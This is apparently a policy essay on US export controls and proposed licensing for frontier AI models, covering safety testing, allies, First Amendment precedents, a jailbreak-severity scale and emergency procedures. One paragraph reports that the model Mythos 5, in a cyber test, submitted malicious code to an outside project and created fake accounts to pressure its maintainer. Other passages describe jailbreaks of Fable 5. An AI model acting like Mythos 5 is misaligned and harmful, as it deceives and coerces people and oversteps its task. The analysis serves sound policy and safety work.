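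Early testing is useful because developers can still change the safeguards. In 2025 AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, each tested several versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the tests revealed a range of vulnerabilities, which helped the company improve the filters.

Testers also need more than an ordinary account. AISI turns off some safety filters to see what a model could do without them, as its *Incident Report* explains, and Anthropic has given government testers unreleased configurations and internal security information. Typing questions into a hosted model is probably not an export under the EAR, but sending a foreign government an unpublished document about how the safeguards work looks much more like a release of technology. If BIS decided to control that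 technology, safety testers could need a licence even if paying customers did not.

The United States could leave the testing to CAISI alone, but it would lose a lot of expertise. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. A second team can also notice what the first missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

An exemption for testers would be easy to write. In his second letter, Lutnick could have added AISI to the list of organisations he cleared to use Mythos 5.

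### Are allies a security risk?

The case for caution is that each additional recipient gives spies another target. Suppose 18 allied governments each held a copy of a model's weights, and each had a 2 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year would be about 30 percent (1 − 0.98^18). A government that took this risk seriously would want its allies to match its own security before it shared anything with them.

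AISI had a serious lapse in July 2026, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project during one of the institute's cyber tests and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm and that the institute has since improved its security and monitoring. Anthropic had similar failures in its own tests, so the incident shows that these models are hard to test rather than that the British institute is unusually careless.

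The history of the atomic bomb offers some support to both sides. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. In 1946, before anyone had caught him, Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share again. Britain did let a spy in, but cutting it off only made it repeat the work and did nothing about American spies such as Theodore Hall.

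Most allies could not repeat the work so quickly with AI, and may turn to Chinese open-weight models instead. So far, though, the politicians who complained in June have mostly called for domestic models. A bigger risk may be that a domestic developer short of computing power builds on Chinese weights, as the American company behind Cursor did.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that a government can't "un-export" a capability once it has spread, which is the best reason for acting before the danger is certain. This is a strong argument against handing out copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against hosted access, because the provider can close an ally's account if something goes wrong. Strict security conditions therefore make sense for an ally that wants its own copy, while an agency like AISI or ENISA could use the model on American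 servers with far less risk.

A short delay for allies is easier to justify than exclusion, since the US government could use the time to repair its own systems. But allied hospitals and power companies run much of the same software. If open-weight models are about seven months behind frontier models in hacking, a two-month delay would take away more than a quarter of the time they have to prepare.

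Allies can also retaliate or become less helpful. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government keeps those machines out of China. Germany, Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the chip industry. If Washington shut these countries out of the models that advanced chips make possible, it would find it harder to ask them to give up sales to China for the sake of a shared technological lead.

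## Could a licensing system be lawful and fair?

A standing licensing system for AI models would be more predictable than sudden letters, but it would have to survive in court, where opponents would probably argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts heard a similar argument when the government treated encryption software as a weapon.

### The encryption cases

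Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. For decades it was mostly a tool of armies and spies, and the State Department kept it on the Munitions List. By the early 1990s ordinary programmers were writing strong encryption software, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting a munition. Three people who wanted to share such software sued.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code for an encryption method he had invented, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. A federal judge in California held in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and that officials had almost unlimited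 discretion to refuse a licence.

The State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* freely but needed a licence to export a disk containing the code printed in it. A judge in Washington upheld the decision in March 1996. He assumed the code was speech but found that the government was regulating what the code could do on a computer, not the ideas in it.

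Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. He lost in the trial court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code does, so the government could regulate code more heavily than an essay.

The rules changed while the cases were going on. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list, though most of the strongest products still needed licences. In January 2000 Commerce let people publish encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address, and let companies sell most encryption products abroad after a one-time review. These changes left little to dispute, and the lawsuits gradually ended.

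| Case | Last ruling on free speech | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Source code is speech, and the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (appeals panel, 1999) | No. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and never did. |
| Karn | The licensing rules were lawful even if source code is speech (trial court, 1996) | It binds no other court. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without ruling on free speech. |
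| Junger | The First Amendment protects source code (appeals court, 2000) | Yes, in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful. |

None of the three cases established that the government can't license code, though people often cite Bernstein as if it did. Foreign competition probably did as much as the lawsuits to end the controls, because by the late 1990s companies in other countries were also selling strong encryption.

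### Are model weights speech?

The argument that weights are speech compares them to source code. Both are files that people publish, study and modify, and a developer makes thousands of deliberate choices about what a model learns and how it answers. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. One Lawfare article goes further, noting that language models learn from a body of speech and arguing that rules aimed at them deserve strict scrutiny, the hardest test in free-speech law. Under that test, the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason for a rule and that no less restrictive rule would work.

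The opposite argument is that weights are part of a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts them with source code, which people use to express ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a California bill in 2024, adds that no human writes or can read the weights. Leading experts needed months just to begin to understand what was happening inside a medium-sized model.

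A reader in another country could have typed in the code from the printed pages of Karn's textbook. But at 5,000 numbers a page, the weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters would fill 400 million pages, and nobody would learn anything from reading them.

The machine argument seems stronger for weights, but it doesn't remove the problem, because people use models to read and write. Salib, a law professor, argues that a model's answers are not protected speech because no protected speaker communicates through them. He still thinks AI gets some protection as a tool for speech, as a loudspeaker does. Under this approach, courts would usually apply intermediate scrutiny, upholding a rule if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than necessary.

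A rule against helping people break into power grids could pass that test, but a rule against criticising the government could not. Even the writers who defended the California bill say courts should strike down a rule of the second kind. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) expects most of the AI rules now in circulation to fail. However, his examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which concern content much more than a rule on hacking does.

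Whether the rule is lawful also depends on whom it restricts. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a German company could not object to losing access on those grounds. But the American company that publishes the model does have these rights, and so do foreigners living in the United States, whom the June order also covered.

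A licensing system would be hardest to defend in court for open-weight models, because requiring a licence to publish looks most like censorship. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the government little room to regulate these models. The issue doesn't currently arise under the EAR, which excludes published software. But the 1996 encryption rules removed that exclusion for encryption software, and BIS could try the same with model weights.

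Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is good advice because the protections would give the system a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights were speech. They would also protect companies against arbitrary officials, even if the court decided that weights were not speech.

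### What courts require of a licensing system

A prior restraint is an order or rule that blocks speech before a court has decided whether it is unlawful, such as the injunction against *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article. Courts are especially suspicious of these restraints because the public can't judge speech it never sees. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights themselves, but that restricting an open release or access through an API would still be a prior restraint.

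The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system after a Baltimore cinema manager, Ronald Freedman, showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Under that ruling, a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that it is unlawful. Any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.

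The Supreme Court requires fewer procedural safeguards when a permit rule does not depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld Chicago's permit requirement for large events in its parks. The city could refuse a permit without going to court, but it needed clear standards, and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal before a judge.

A licence based on how well a model can break into computers looks more like the park permit, while one based on which subjects a model will discuss is closer to film censorship. A test of dangerous abilities would probably involve some of both, so a careful legislature would meet the stricter standard, which applies to film censorship.

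The export rules would struggle to meet even the looser standard. The Bernstein panel objected in 1999 that the 90-day limit on licence decisions stopped applying once officials referred a case to the President, and that applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. Congress has since exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or that BIS exceeded its powers, as Legion did in June. It can also appeal within the Commerce Department, which has no fixed deadline to respond.

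### Proposals for a standing system

Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein wrote that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set "meaningful standards and a defined process". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. He limited this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

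Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, went further. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he proposed five requirements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use.
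3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access an employee has.
4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for any decision to block a model. But his list of risks to test for now ends with "other key national security risks", which is much vaguer than the four dangers he named in June. An official could use that phrase to cover almost anything, including the suspicion of Chinese access that may have prompted the June order. Congress would do better to use the June list and specifically name any risk it adds.

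*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals from members of Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which no advanced model could be released without approval. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. She has revised it since *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it in July as H.R. 9925. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise testing, with power to block dangerous models.

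None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft senators were negotiating in September would have done so. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

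Unless Congress passes them first, these proposals will also lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything the Democrats pass. In that case, the letters and the secret framework would remain in place.

### Why some people reject licensing

David Sacks, who defended the June order, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up can't.

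However, some details of the plan suggest that it is not an attempt at regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than the new law in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. Sacks's own position is also awkward, because an order by private letter gives a small company even less protection than a licensing law would.

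The R Street Institute objects mainly to arbitrary power. It thinks the June letter amounted to the mandatory approval that Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier, and warns that any future administration could use the same tool against a company it dislikes. R Street also cites the administration's AI Action Plan, which promised to keep red tape away from AI companies. But it concludes that the United States needs durable, predictable frameworks, so parts of its case also support a well-designed statute.

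The Cato Institute's concern about a bill that relies on voluntary standards and private auditors is different: auditors who get blamed for missing something may push developers to block lawful answers. Anthropic's new filter already causes more false alarms in ordinary coding, so a licensing system could easily lead to overblocking too. Regulators could reduce the problem by measuring how much harmless work a safeguard blocks as well as how many attacks it stops.

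### How bad is a jailbreak?

A licensing system needs a way to decide when a flaw in a released model is serious enough to withdraw it. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for this. The scale it is drafting with other companies would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | Even experts could work much faster |
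| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | People are already sharing it online |

Anthropic's June outline gives no formula for combining the scores, and adding them would work badly. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. Amazon's jailbreak might get 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, and 3 each for ease and discoverability, because R Street describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The total is 7. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a jailbreak that unlocks nearly all of a model's hacking abilities but takes a lot of skill to find and use. It might score 3, 3, 1 and 0, which also adds up to 7, though it is far more dangerous.

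The government would do better to use the first two criteria to decide whether to act, and the other two to decide how quickly. Anthropic groups the criteria similarly, since the first two describe what an attacker gains and the other two describe how soon that could cause trouble.

Companies that sell the models are drafting the scale, so an outside body should check it. Comparing each model with those already available also creates a problem. If two companies release equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of either could score low because the other is available. A regulator could avoid this by comparing both with the models available on a fixed earlier date.

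Officials also couldn't use the scale to settle every dispute about access. A Chinese agent who gained access to Mythos 5 through an approved company would not need a jailbreak to use the model's hacking abilities, so officials would need a separate standard for vetting users.

### Designing a fair procedure

A law for AI models could copy most of the FAA's procedure for emergency suspensions. Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the FAA can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there really is an emergency, and the board has five days to answer. If the board finds no emergency, the suspension is on hold while the board considers the full appeal, which it must decide within 60 days.

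| Design choice | The June order | A fairer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | No published criteria | Publish the risks and scoring rules, but keep the test questions secret |
| Who judges | The Commerce Secretary, without interagency review | Independent testers report, an official decides with written reasons, and a separate board reviews |
| Deadlines | None for a decision to lift the controls | 30 days to review a model before release, and five days to review an emergency order |
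| Appeal | Within the Commerce Department, with no fixed deadline | To the board, then to a court that can see secret evidence |
| Expiry | None | Emergency orders end after 14 days unless a court extends them |
| Equal treatment | Only Anthropic's models | Run the same tests on every comparable model, and act on all that fail |

The hardest choice is what to do if the government misses the 30-day deadline. If the model stays blocked, officials can refuse it by doing nothing. If the developer may release it, a short-staffed agency could let a dangerous model through. Under the *Freedman* approach, the government must go to court for more time, which at least forces it to say what it is worried about.

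Independent review would also be hard to secure. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary signed the June letter. The government's testers at CAISI also work there. A review board would need members whom the Secretary couldn't dismiss for disagreeing, and recent Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for Congress to protect officials from dismissal. A right to appeal to an ordinary federal court would be a safer guarantee of independence.

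A company that chooses and pays its own private tester may look for a lenient one. Instead, the regulator could assign licensed testers at random and collect the fees itself.

### What would have happened in June?

Under this procedure, the government would have tested Fable 5 before its release on June 9. It would probably have cleared the model, if the New York Times was right that Commerce's testing had found no significant concerns. It would also have learned how far it trusted the safeguards at that point, rather than from a phone call.

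Amazon's warning would still have arrived on June 11, and officials could still have issued an emergency order the next day, but the order would have had to include the evidence. Anthropic could have asked for a review by June 14, and the board would have had to answer by June 19. Checking whether other models could do the same tasks doesn't take long. If the board had got the results Anthropic later published, Fable 5 would have been back after about a week instead of 18 days.

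The equal treatment rule might have prevented the order. Officials would have had to run the tasks on GPT-5.5 as well. They would have found that it had the same abilities, and would then have had to shut down both models or neither. Shutting down two of the most widely used American models over that report would have been much harder to defend.

If officials had shown the board stronger evidence than the government published, such as a single convincing example of the far worse jailbreaks they described to Fox Business, Fable 5 might have stayed off for longer, and with good reason.

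Mythos 5 would have needed a separate decision. The government could have asked Anthropic to remove a suspicious customer from Project Glasswing, or limited the model to vetted organisations while it investigated. Either step would have addressed the concern about Chinese access without cutting off the NSA's red teams.

### Could it act fast enough?

Suppose that on a Friday night someone posts a jailbreak online that works on the first try, and criminals begin using it against hospitals. Requiring a hearing before any order would be too slow. Under the FAA's approach, the order takes effect first and the review comes afterwards. In June about nine hours passed between the first phone call and the shutdown, and the procedure above would not have lengthened that. Officials would need someone on duty at night with the authority to sign the order, and each company would need someone to receive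 it. Anthropic is already setting up round-the-clock monitoring for reports of jailbreaks.

An emergency order could also restrict some uses of a model without switching it off. Anthropic's filters block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. The government could order the company to widen that margin until every request about computer security went to a weaker model. This would inconvenience programmers for a few days without affecting, for example, a student writing an essay. The order wouldn't depend on nationality, so the company could carry it out without checking anybody's passport.

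Officials might be tempted to call every worry an emergency, since that lets them act first. The law could discourage this by barring a second order on the same evidence and by requiring the government to publish its reasons, with any secrets removed, once the danger has passed.

Speed would help much less with an open-weight model, because the government would have to find the danger before publication. That is also the stage at which the First Amendment is most likely to restrict the government.
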